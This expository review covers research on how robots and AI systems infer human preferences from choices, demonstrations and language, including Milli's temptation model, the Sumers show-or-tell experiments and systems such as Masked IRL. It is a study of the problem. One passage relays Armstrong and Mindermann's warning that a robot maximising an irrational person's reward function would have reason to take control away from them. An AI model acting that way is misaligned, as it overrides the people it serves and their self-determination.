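It might seem that researchers could compare models of people's mistakes by seeing which best predicts behaviour. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, shows that the best predictor is not always the best guide to what people want. Her proof uses an abstract example, which we can turn into lunches. Of nine people, three prefer salad and six prefer doughnuts:

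| | Eat salad | Eat a sandwich | Eat a doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer salad | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefer doughnuts | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A gets these proportions exactly right. Model B wrongly predicts that two-thirds of the people who prefer doughnuts will eat a sandwich. Both models use the assumption that the two tastes are equally common. If someone eats a sandwich, model A gives a 50% probability that they prefer doughnuts, and model B gives 67%. Model B is more accurate, because two of the three sandwich eaters do prefer doughnuts. Its mistake about behaviour happens to cancel out the mistaken assumption about how common each taste is. A researcher who saw only the lunches could not tell that this had happened.

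A program could learn people's biases from tasks where the goal is already known, instead of being given a list of biases in advance. If someone keeps taking a bad route when they are known to be heading for the café, the program can learn how they go wrong and allow for it when their goal is unknown. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They also tested a version without known goals, which started by assuming that people were close to optimal. Learning the decision process could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the programs had to use an approximate planning method that could be learned from data, and this lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

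That was a limitation of the method, and better learning programs might overcome it. A harder problem is that the method depends on someone saying what the goals in the known tasks are, and on the person making the same kind of mistakes elsewhere. Someone who plans well in a board game with a stated goal may still give in to temptation when passing a doughnut shop.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how someone reaches a decision, not just at what they do. In their example, a poker player with a very strong hand stays in against an opponent who is acting confidently. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has better cards. These opposite goals lead to the same decision, but we could tell which goal she had if we could see whether she was calculating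 the odds or reading his face. With a human brain, we would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents the opponent. It would be easier to ask her to think aloud, which Ericsson and Simon considered one of the more reliable kinds of report.

### How people work out what others like

If people can infer each other's preferences despite the mistakes people make, a robot might be able to copy how they do it. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students 47 cards. Each card showed a person's choice between bags of sweets or, for half of the students, between sets of electric shocks. Every chosen option included a sweet or shock called X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet X or could tolerate shock X.

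The students thought the strongest evidence of a preference for X came from someone who took X alone when A, B, C and D were also on offer separately. They learned little from someone who took a bag containing X, A, B and C instead of D, who may just have wanted more sweets. A program that applied the noisily rational model ranked the same choices in almost the same order as the students did on average. The rank correlation was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, and the researchers had not fitted the program to the students' answers.

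This is good evidence that people reason about choices roughly as the model does, but it does not show that their conclusions are correct. The people on the cards were imaginary, so there was no fact about whether they liked X. If students and programs use the same assumption, their answers will also match when the assumption is wrong. For example, if the same pair was always on the right in the stockings experiment, both would probably infer that the shoppers preferred that pair.

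Armstrong and Mindermann think people can read each other's preferences because they share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A robot could adopt those assumptions too, but people share them only up to a point. One study found systematic differences between how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So a robot that copied human judgements about what counts as a mistake would have to copy those of particular people.

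### Choosing the restaurant before the meal

Milli considers a person on a diet who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard but occasionally gives in and eats them. A robot that learned only from what the person ate might try to help by moving the biscuits to the kitchen table. Hiding the biscuits is better evidence of what the person wants than eating them, because the person chose to hide them when they were not tempted.

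She studies this using a theory by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses something from it. Each item has a commitment value, c, which is how much the person wants it when nothing is tempting them, and a temptation value, t. At the table, they choose the item with the highest c + t. Before they go, they value a menu at:

value of menu = highest (c + t) on the menu − highest t on the menu

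The second part is the cost of being tempted. The table shows two people who are choosing between salad and cake.

| | Person who wants salad | Person who wants cake |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | c = 5, t = 0 | c = 2, t = 3 |
| Cake | c = 2, t = 4 | c = 5, t = 1 |
| Choice when both are on the menu | Cake (6 against 5) | Cake (6 against 5) |
| Value of a salad-only restaurant | 5 | 2 |
| Value of a cake-only restaurant | 2 | 5 |
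| Value of a restaurant with both | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

The two people would order the same thing from every menu, but one would rather go somewhere that serves only salad and the other somewhere that serves only cake. No record of their meals could reveal this difference. Milli proves that, whatever someone has eaten, another person with exactly the opposite commitment preferences could have made the same choices.

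If we ask people which restaurant they would rather go to, their answers immediately separate what they want from the mistakes they make. Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus, but Milli shows that these fall into at most 55 groups, and a person who fits the theory is indifferent between menus in the same group. A program can therefore rank every menu without comparing them all. The number of questions it needs grows roughly in proportion to n² log n for n dishes, or n log n if an approximate ranking is enough.

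This works only if people can foresee their own temptation, as Beth does. Alice expects to order the salad, so she would see no reason to avoid the restaurant that serves both. The method also assumes that a robot should follow what people want before they are tempted. That seems right for the biscuits, but less obviously so for someone who plans every evening to work through the weekend and is always glad when friends talk them out of it.

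### What counts as a preference

Some of these difficulties come from disagreement about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer choice that did not depend on claims about people's minds. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. To be consistent, she must not buy the second at other prices if she could still afford the first. On a strict reading, a preference is only this pattern in someone's choices, so Alice prefers the doughnut and has no hidden preference for a program to miss.

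Treating every choice as a preference would make a robot's task much easier, but it ignores the possibility of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often a reasonable approximation, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. The strict reading also makes it hard to explain Beth's behaviour. She takes the long route to the café, but would buy a doughnut if she walked past the shop. A small change of route reverses her choice even though her tastes stay the same.

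The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2011), argues that a preference is a mental state in which a person compares alternatives by taking into account everything that matters to them. Choices also depend on beliefs, so they cannot define a preference on their own. In one of the walks that Evans and colleagues used, for example, someone sets off for a noodle shop, finds it closed and eats at the vegetarian café nearby. An observer who knew that the noodle shop was closed, but not that the walker thought it was open, might conclude that the walker had wanted the café from the start.

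Hausman's account explains why a program needs information about what people believe. But it does not guarantee that a person's preferences are complete or stable, and someone who forms a preference when asked may have had none beforehand.

Many behavioural economists take a third view, that a person's true preferences are what they would choose with full information, complete attention, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. The models of Alice similarly combine a reward function that represents what she wants with a decision process that contains her faults. If a program can identify the faults, it can remove them and keep the rest.

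Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that separating people's preferences from their mistakes treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. Suppose Alice knew everything about nutrition and never made an error of logic. She might still want a doughnut more when she can smell it than when she cannot. Neither desire is a mistake in reasoning, so we could not decide which one to keep by correcting her reasoning.

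The objection is hard to answer if the aim is to find one ranking that covers everything Alice will ever choose. But a robot may not need such a ranking, because some mistakes are easier to identify. Alice expected to reach the café and did not, so her prediction was false whichever lunch is better for her. If someone pointed this out, she might start taking the long route, like Beth, or decide that she doesn't mind stopping for a doughnut. A robot could learn something useful from either response without assuming that she has an inner rational self.

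The figure of 12 points for the café against 1 for the doughnut is more doubtful, because it leaves out discounting. Neither Alice nor Beth compares the two lunches in that way. A robot that used those figures would do best by steering Alice past the shop, whatever she said at the door. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot built to maximise an irrational person's reward function has a reason to take control away from them, and admit that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination. Alice may want help getting past the doughnut shop, but she may also want to be free to change her mind when she gets there, and a reward function that scores only lunches leaves out that second wish.

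## Showing and telling compared

Alice could tell a robot that she wants to be free to change her mind, but it is hard to think of a walk that would show this. Other wishes are easier to show than to say, so it would help to know which method works better for which wishes. Most studies cover only one method, but Theodore Sumers, Mark Ho and their colleagues had some people show and others tell in the same task.

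### Collecting shapes

In Sumers, Ho and Griffiths's *Show or Tell?* (2020), pairs of people played a computer game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to move a robot around the screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The 20 shapes were in four clusters, and the learner had time to visit only one. The learner could see the coloured shapes but not their values. Circles added points, squares subtracted them and triangles were worth nothing. The colour determined how many points a circle or square added or subtracted. For half of the players, pink circles were the most valuable.

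The other player, the teacher, watched the learner and could see what every object was worth. After each of the ten rounds, some teachers typed messages to the learner, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. In each group, some teachers could also see the shapes and colours, while the rest saw only the values.

The table gives the learners' average final scores for the 164 pairs in the analysis. The highest possible score was 186.

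| | Teacher saw values, shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 (42 pairs) | 59 (39 pairs) |
| Demonstrations | 98 (36 pairs) | 105 (47 pairs) |

Another 55 people played alone, seeing only the shapes and colours, and they also averaged 59. People therefore did about as well alone as they did with messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours.

These teachers could not write "pink circles are best", because they didn't know which objects were pink circles. Instead they wrote that the first object had been worth −7, or that the top left corner was the best place to go. These messages were true of the round that had just finished but helped little in the next one. Teachers who demonstrated did not need to know what the learner saw. They collected the most valuable objects, and the learner could notice that these were circles. Most of these teachers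 played as well as they could, whether or not they could see the colours.

Messages conveyed finer detail when the teacher could see the colours. Sumers and colleagues used a form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much weight learners gave each feature in the last three rounds. Learners who watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles in general. Only those who received messages from a teacher who saw the colours gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape.

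A robot and its owner are also likely to perceive a scene differently. The experiment hid features only from the teacher, so it seems to favour demonstrations only where the robot detects what its owner misses. If a robot cannot detect a laptop, it will record only a curved path, however often its owner steers the arm around the laptop.

### When the rule gets complicated

In *Show or tell?* (*Cognition*, 2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues tested whether the best method depends on what people are teaching. They used a similar game with eight kinds of object, which were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Each kind was worth either 1 point or −1. The rule separating the two values had three levels of difficulty, measured by how many times its shortest logical statement mentions a feature. The simplest rule needed one mention, such as "blue", the intermediate rule needed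 four, as in "pink and solid, or blue and hollow", and the hardest needed six.

After ten rounds, the learners said what they thought each kind of object was worth. Across 208 pairs, learners who had received messages answered more accurately than those who had watched demonstrations. Accuracy fell in both groups as the rule became more complex, but it fell more after demonstrations. According to the researchers' fitted model, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high after messages as after demonstrations with the simplest rule, 2.3 times as high with the intermediate rule, and 3.6 times as high with the hardest. These figures are approximate because the model assumes that the gap widens steadily with complexity.

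Sumers and colleagues thought that messages worked better because a teacher can name the features in the rule, while someone watching a demonstration has to work out which features matter. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, they hid the colour, shape and fill from some teachers. This made messages, but not demonstrations, much less effective. Even with the simplest rule, learners who relied on messages from these teachers scored fewer points over the game than learners who watched demonstrations. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round, but most found this too difficult.

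Teachers found the intermediate rule easy to demonstrate, but learners found it hard to learn from the demonstrations. The same may be true of teaching a household robot, although guiding a heavy arm takes more effort than playing a game. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulations with artificial agents, where demonstrations worked better for easy tasks and language worked better for hard ones.

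The rules in the 2023 experiments were logical combinations of visible features, and the teachers could not answer questions. Sumers and colleagues point out that people often teach dance, music, cooking and sport by demonstration, even though each has a large vocabulary of its own.

Some preferences about the mug are more like the intermediate rule than they may seem. Suppose someone wants the robot to keep coffee away from the laptop when the laptop is open, and away from the papers beside it when the laptop is closed. They can say this in one sentence, but to show it they would have to give demonstrations with the laptop open and with it closed. A reward function that gives the laptop and the papers one fixed weight each could not represent the rule, so the designer would have to add features that combine each object with whether the laptop is open.

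### What the teachers already knew

The researchers decided what each object was worth and showed these values to all of the teachers on their screens. The teachers therefore didn't have to work out whether they liked pink circles, for example, and couldn't be mistaken about it. These experiments compare ways of conveying something a person already knows. They do not test whether people know what they want, or whether their behaviour would reveal their preferences if they didn't know them.

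The demonstrations were also unusually good. In the second experiment of 2023, 75% of them earned the highest possible score for the round. Teachers could see in the game which objects to collect, but drivers have no such guide to how large a gap they would want as passengers.

Teachers who saw only the values most resemble people with a latent preference. They knew which objects were good but could not say what the good ones had in common. Similarly, someone might dislike certain movements of a robot arm without knowing that the cause is its speed near their hand. Demonstrations worked much better than messages for these teachers, which is some evidence for showing a robot what to do when people cannot describe what they want. But these teachers saw exactly how good each object was, and a person's sense of what they like may be much vaguer.

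People may also behave differently because they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. The task was to move across a grid of tiles, and the learner was unsure about the coloured ones. People showing the task visited a greater variety of coloured tiles. They also averaged 1.38 returns to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for people just doing it. A program using the noisily rational model could conclude that the people teaching liked revisiting tiles, unless it took into account that they were trying to teach.

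### Inferring a reward from a sentence

A program can interpret a sentence in the same way, by inferring why a helpful person would have chosen it. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an expert advising mushroom pickers. The expert can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", which names an action, or a description, such as "blue mushrooms are bad", which gives information about the reward function. Instructions work well for the mushrooms in front of the listener, but this one is no help in a patch without a spotted red mushroom, where the description would still apply.

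The researchers assume that people choose sentences in much the same way as the noisily rational model assumes they choose paths:

P(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w))

Here u is the sentence and w is the list of weights in the speaker's reward function. U is the average reward per decision that a listener would earn by taking the sentence literally:

U = (1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × average reward later

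H, the horizon, is the number of decisions the speaker expects the sentence to guide. If H is 1, only the present decision counts, and as H grows, later decisions matter more. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from the sentence.

Suppose a person has time to give a robot one warning, either "keep the mug away from the laptop" or "keep the mug away from my face". If the robot ignores the laptop, this costs the person 3 points. If it ignores their face, this costs either 1 point or 5, and the robot starts with a 50% probability for each. β is 1. Each warning prevents one cost and leaves the other. If the cost for the face is 1, the probability that the person mentions the laptop is:

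exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.88

If the cost for the face is 5, the same calculation gives 0.12. So when the person mentions the laptop but not the face, the robot raises the probability that the cost for the face is 1 from 50% to 88%.

This assumes the person was thinking about future trips that pass both the laptop and their face. They may have been thinking only about today's trip, which passes the laptop but not their face. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

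| What the person had in mind | Mentions laptop if face costs 1 | Mentions laptop if face costs 5 | Probability that face costs only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future trips | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Today's trip | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.92 | 0.54 | 63% |

The last row shows what the robot should conclude if it doesn't know which trips the person meant. In simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a listener that assumed too long a horizon generalised too far and did worse than one that took the speaker literally. Inferring the horizon along with the weights reduced this risk.

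The researchers tested the model on 99 people playing a mushroom guide. After learning the game, they chose advice for tourists from menus of instructions and descriptions. Some tourists would visit only the patch on the screen, while others would also visit one or three patches that the guide could not see. People mostly gave instructions for the single patch and descriptions for longer trips. A program that took the advice literally would average 0.79 out of a possible 1.75 points in a new patch, while one that inferred both the weights and the horizon would average 0.94.

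These guides also knew the rewards and chose from a menu of everything they could say. Someone speaking freely at their desk may mention the laptop because they never thought about their face. The robot in the example would then be 88% confident that their face matters little, because the model counts the oversight as a deliberate choice. The business students missed more than half of their own objectives, which suggests that this could happen often.

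### Interviews by language models

A robot that asks questions depends less on people thinking of everything themselves. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes about which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for people to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health.

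Other people wrote a description of their preferences instead. For the articles, two further groups judged existing examples. Altogether, 388 people took part. Each person then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used what they had said earlier to estimate how likely they were to answer yes to each one. Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, and how quickly that probability rose during the interview.

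Interviews did better than written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons on the measure that rewarded speed, and in six of ten on the final result. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for the loaf of bread. For the articles, interviews with open-ended questions also did significantly better than having people judge existing examples. People found interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

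One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people may not fully understand their own preferences. It could also be an oversight that a single question would have corrected. People did not seem to realise how much they had left out. Those who described the articles they liked were asked how well their descriptions covered their preferences, and their average rating was 5.3 on a seven-point scale. After they saw the test cases, it fell to 3.9.

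An interviewer could also influence the preferences it asks about. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a description, and found no overall shift. This is reassuring, but changes in opposite directions could cancel out in a comparison between groups. The researchers also judged success by another set of stated preferences, the articles people said they would like to read. They did not check which articles people read or whether they enjoyed them.

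Later work suggests that the order of the questions matters. In an example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), a benchmark for language models, one model began with general questions about restaurants and soon found out that the person avoided spicy food, while another began with particular dishes and took longer. Most people who avoid spicy food could say so if asked, although the benchmark calls this a latent preference. Interviews are well suited to preferences like this, but they are less likely to reveal how hard a person wants a robot to grip their arm.

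People may also need different kinds of questions. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that asks people what they want as they use it. Their responses seemed to vary more between people than between tasks, and people began to develop preferences about how the system should ask. The follow-up lasted three days and had only three participants, so the finding is tentative.

### People who can speak but not demonstrate

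Teaching a robot a new task often takes hundreds of good demonstrations, usually given by remote control. Bıyık argues in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that most people cannot provide these. People with paralysis may be unable to guide a robot's arm even once, although a kitchen robot may be more useful to them than to most people.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis that limited the use of their arms. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. They then expressed their preferences about its speed, how close it came and how often it announced what it was doing. Each person used three methods, in varying order:

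- They filled in a questionnaire, which took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- They chose between pairs of robot behaviours. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes, when they had completed about 41.
- They watched the task in stages and said or typed whatever they thought of it. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, and their comments ranged from 4 words to 226.

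People found commenting less demanding than comparing pairs on every measure of workload. Commenting took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but they rated it less mentally and physically demanding.

Testing commenting against judging pairs was rather unfair to pairs, because few designers would ask someone to judge every pair. Eighteen options make 153 pairs, but a person with consistent preferences could find their favourite in 17 comparisons. At the speed these participants worked, that would still have taken about 12 minutes, twice as long as commenting. Bıyık also reports that in his group's work, learning from comments was almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons, partly because people had to watch only one movement at a time.

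A comment such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" does not specify how a robot should behave the rest of the time. Shankar and colleagues used a language model to sort each person's comments with a framework from occupational therapy, taking into account their disability and the stage of the task. The model then wrote a default setting for the robot and any exceptions, with a reason for each. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when approaching someone's side, because they had said this made them uncomfortable. The system turned these rules into decision trees, and a second language model checked that the trees were complete and unambiguous.

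Participants mostly agreed that the resulting settings suited them and said they would be willing to use the robot. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and consistent with what people had asked for. But the study did not run the rules on a physical robot during everyday tasks, or test whether they led to better behaviour than the questionnaire answers would have. The participants approved of a plan based on their own comments, and they might change their minds when the robot is moving towards their wheelchair.

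The study had no group that gave demonstrations, so it did not measure how much a robot misses by relying on comments. Without comments, though, someone who cannot demonstrate may be left with a robot that behaves the way its manufacturer chose. The participants didn't have to describe a good movement from scratch, since they could watch the robot and say what bothered them. People who can neither speak clearly nor type would need another way to respond. Shankar and colleagues suggest that a robot could watch their faces for discomfort, which would again mean inferring what people want from what they show.

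## Household robots that learn from demonstrations and language together

Teachers in the shape-collecting games could either show or tell, but someone teaching a robot at home can combine demonstrations with words, and each can fill gaps in the other. A demonstration might show that a person is avoiding something near the laptop, and the person can say in a few words what it is. Since 2024, Andreea Bobu, a roboticist now at MIT, and her colleagues have built several systems that use a language model to connect what people say with what they do.

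### Explaining why two demonstrations differ

Suppose someone asks a robot to throw away a can and demonstrates the task twice. They steer the robot straight across a shirt on the floor the first time, and around a drill on the floor the second time. The instruction doesn't mention shirts or drills, so it cannot explain the difference. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) treats differences like this as evidence of an unstated preference.

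An earlier system had asked a language model which objects mattered for an instruction, then hid the rest of the scene from the robot. This stops a robot from learning coincidences. But the model might decide that only the can and the bin matter, and a robot that cannot see the drill cannot learn to avoid it. Peng and colleagues added a way to find what the instruction leaves out:

1. The program looks for two demonstrations of the same instruction that follow clearly different paths, even though the language model considers the same objects relevant in both scenes.
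2. It describes the two starting scenes to the language model GPT-4 and says that the person behaved differently in them.
3. GPT-4 proposes preferences that could explain this, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability.
4. If one explanation stands out, the program adopts it. Otherwise, the robot asks the person.
5. GPT-4 decides again which objects matter, this time taking the preference into account. The robot then learns to imitate the demonstrations with everything else hidden.

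To decide whether to ask, the program calculates the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when one explanation dominates and high when several are about equally likely:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the probability of each explanation, and Σ means summing over all of them. The researchers set the threshold at 1. If GPT-4 gives three explanations probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is 0.39 and the robot goes ahead without asking. If four explanations are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 and the robot asks.

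Low entropy means GPT-4 assigns most of the probability to one explanation, but that explanation can still be wrong. Someone may steer around the drill because they once tripped over it. If GPT-4 assigns a 90% probability to the explanation that they want to avoid electronics, the robot will not ask, and will later steer around a phone but not a toolbox.

GPT-4 also receives no information about how the two paths differ. It can guess that the drill matters, but not that the person wants to stay half a metre away from it. The robot can learn that distance only by imitating the demonstrations.

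### From a drill to a laptop

Peng and colleagues first tested the system on nine simulated scenarios in which a robot arm picked up, placed or swept objects on a table. Each scenario had a hidden preference, such as picking only ripe tomatoes, not putting things on electronics, or sweeping food around a stove only when the stove was hot. A program that followed the preference produced 20 demonstrations for each scenario, ten with the important feature and ten without it. The test scenes included objects that fitted the preference but had not appeared in the demonstrations.

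The system tended to do better than both the earlier system and plain imitation of the demonstrations. The difference was statistically significant in four of the nine scenarios. If the system had no advantage, we would expect fewer than one significant result by chance, so the four are probably not all luck. But the other five scenarios are inconclusive, and each trained robot faced only five test scenes.

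The researchers then studied preferences that GPT-4 could not be expected to guess, such as a person's favourite food. Entropy was higher for these than for the general preferences, as it should be for the robot to know when to ask. Twelve people read short background stories, such as having guests over for dinner, and typed what they would prefer in each situation. For comparison, they also corrected GPT-4's list of relevant features by hand. They found typing a preference less demanding and much less frustrating than correcting the list.

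Robots trained with the typed preferences succeeded more often than robots that had to guess. The researchers judged success by the lists of features that the same people had corrected by hand. The study therefore tested whether GPT-4 could turn a person's sentence into roughly the list that person would have made. None of the 12 people gave a demonstration, and all of them had seen the full list of available features before typing.

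Finally, the researchers tried the system on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A person steered it by remote control around a drill but straight across a shirt. Spot then avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in any demonstration, and walked across a pair of trousers. In another task, it learned to use a recycling bin if there was one and an ordinary bin otherwise. Peng and colleagues report that Spot completed both tasks consistently, but give no success rates.

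The laptop shows what the language model adds. Nothing in the recordings connects a drill with a laptop, so a program that only imitated them would have no basis for treating the two alike. GPT-4 made the connection using its general knowledge of what people tend to want. Its guess was right because the researchers had decided in advance that the imaginary user wanted to avoid electronics. For a real owner, the guess would be right only if they avoided the drill for the usual reason.

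### Using a sentence to rule out coincidences

When a vase always stands beside a laptop, a robot cannot tell from demonstrations alone which of the two a person is avoiding. A sentence from the person can settle the question if the robot's program uses it to rule out one of the objects. Hwang and colleagues designed a method that uses language this way, called Masked IRL (inverse reinforcement learning).

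The robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. At each moment, 19 numbers describe the scene: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A neural network learns a reward function directly from these numbers rather than from hand-chosen features such as distance from the laptop. This makes the network flexible, but also prone to learning coincidental patterns in the demonstrations.

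A language model reads the person's instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. These marks are called a mask. For "stay away from the laptop", the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop are relevant, and everything else is not. During training, the program changes one irrelevant number at a time by a random amount and checks whether the predicted reward changes. If it does, the program adds a penalty:

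masking loss = average over demonstrations of Σ (1 − m) × |reward after the change − reward before|

m is 1 for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one, so changes to relevant numbers cost nothing. The sum covers all 19 numbers at every moment of a demonstration. The program then looks for a reward function that minimises:

total loss = how badly it explains the demonstrations + λ × masking loss

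λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose the person and the laptop were on the same side of the desk in every demonstration. One candidate reward function gives points for distance from the laptop, and another gives points for distance from the person. Both explain the demonstrations equally well. The program then changes the person's recorded position slightly and leaves the laptop where it was. The laptop function's score stays at 5, so it gets no penalty, while the person function's score drops from 5 to 3.8, a penalty of 1.2. The program therefore chooses the laptop function.

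A simpler method is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. This worked well when the mask was perfect, but poorly with masks from a language model, because the program could no longer use a number that had been marked irrelevant by mistake. With a penalty, the program can still use such a number if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters.

Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward function picked the better of two new paths. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an existing method that used the instruction but no mask, which needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Five demonstrations of each preference were often enough, but that figure excludes a lot of earlier training. In one comparison, the program had already learned from 400 demonstrations, ten for each of 40 other preferences.

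### Using a path to interpret a sentence

Instructions can be as ambiguous as demonstrations. Someone who says "stay away" while guiding a robot's arm may assume it is obvious what to avoid. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to explain why the two paths differed. If the demonstration keeps well clear of a laptop and the shortest path does not, "stay away" probably means "stay away from the laptop".

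The test instructions left out either the object ("stay close") or what to do about it ("table"). The language model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. There were three possible objects and two options for what to do about each, so a random guess would be right a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time otherwise, or about 42% overall.

Using the demonstration to interpret an ambiguous instruction also made the masks more accurate. Without this step, only 53% of the numbers that the language model marked as relevant really were, compared with 71% with it. Even when the instruction was clear from the start, the figure was only 79%. The researchers used GPT-4o for the masks and GPT-5 to interpret the instructions, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

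For a test on a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers compared the path that each learned reward function ranked highest with the best path available. With masks from the language model, the average shortfall in true reward was 44.8% smaller than with the existing method.

In all of these tests, the researchers chose the weights that made up the true reward. In simulation, a program produced both the paths and the instructions. On the real arm, the experts demonstrated whichever preference they were given. Each weight was +1, −1 or 0, so a sentence listing what to approach, avoid and ignore would have described the preference completely. The tests did not include preferences that demonstrations might convey better than words, such as how long a detour someone would accept to keep coffee away from their laptop.

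### Not caring and not paying attention

A person showing a robot how to move a mug near a laptop may not care how close the mug comes to it, or may be too busy keeping the mug upright to think about the distance. Merker and colleagues studied how a robot could tell which. In their model, θ is how much a feature, such as distance from the laptop, matters to the person, and β is how consistently the person attends to it. A demonstration looks the same whether θ or β is zero.

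Suppose the mug can pass the laptop on the near side or the far side, and the two paths are otherwise equally good. The far side is worth θ points more to the person. Under the noisily rational model, the person chooses the far side with probability exp(βθ) / (1 + exp(βθ)).

| | θ | β before the robot asks | Takes far side | β after the robot asks | Takes far side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not care | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
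| Cares but was not attending | 3 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 95% |

If the robot asks both people to pay attention to the laptop, only the one who cares behaves differently. A robot that starts with a 50% probability that the person cares would raise that probability to about 87% after three new demonstrations on the far side.

The robot first has to work out what to ask about. Merker and colleagues assume that people keep a feature fairly constant when they attend to it. Three demonstrations that pass the laptop at 29, 30 and 31 centimetres have a variance of 1, while three that pass at 12, 30 and 45 centimetres have almost the same average distance but a variance of 273. What counts as a large variance depends on the feature, so the program compares each variance with those of simulated demonstrators who either attended to that feature or ignored it. It then works out which set of features the person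 most likely neglected.

The distance from a fork or an apple will also vary a lot, because most people have no reason to control it. To avoid pointless questions, a language model first removes features that a typical person would not consider important for the task. The robot then names the neglected feature, for example by saying that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. The program relies on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest.

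Variance is an imperfect sign of inattention. Someone who wants more room when the mug is full will vary the distance deliberately. Someone who pays no attention to the laptop may still pass it at a constant distance, because the arm moves most easily along one path. A person who does not care about the laptop may also move the arm further away because the robot mentioned it. In the example, the robot would treat three such demonstrations as good evidence that the person had cared all along.

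### What the extra demonstrations added

In simulation, requests that named the neglected features usually led to a good reward function with fewer extra demonstrations than requests about randomly chosen features. The simulated teachers ignored features exactly as the method assumes, so this shows that the method works if people ignore features the same way.

The study with people is more informative. Each of the 12 participants guided a real robot arm after three kinds of request: the robot simply asked for demonstrations, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers scored the learned reward functions on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the worst available path and the best. Scores rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. They fell by 0.018 when it only asked for demonstrations and by 0.016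 when it showed its own attempt.

These differences were statistically significant but small, and they depended on how the program used the recordings. The program gave the new demonstrations extra influence over a feature only when the robot had named that feature. Without this adjustment, the score after naming a feature fell by 0.017, almost exactly as much as after a plain request. When Merker and colleagues applied the adjustment to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant.

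The researchers argue that the adjustment is justified only if the robot has told the person what to focus on, since otherwise the robot has no way to determine what the person was attending to. This is a reasonable defence of the system as a whole, but it means that most of the measured benefit may have come from the program having information about which feature to look at rather than from better demonstrations.

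People usually said afterwards that they had emphasised the feature the robot named, whereas those who watched its attempt often misidentified the problem. But when the robot named the laptop, participants' average distance from it hardly changed, and they differed more from one another. Naming a feature does not tell people what the robot needs to learn about it. Merker and colleagues think that some people took the request to mean "show me a safe working distance" and others "stay as far away as you can".

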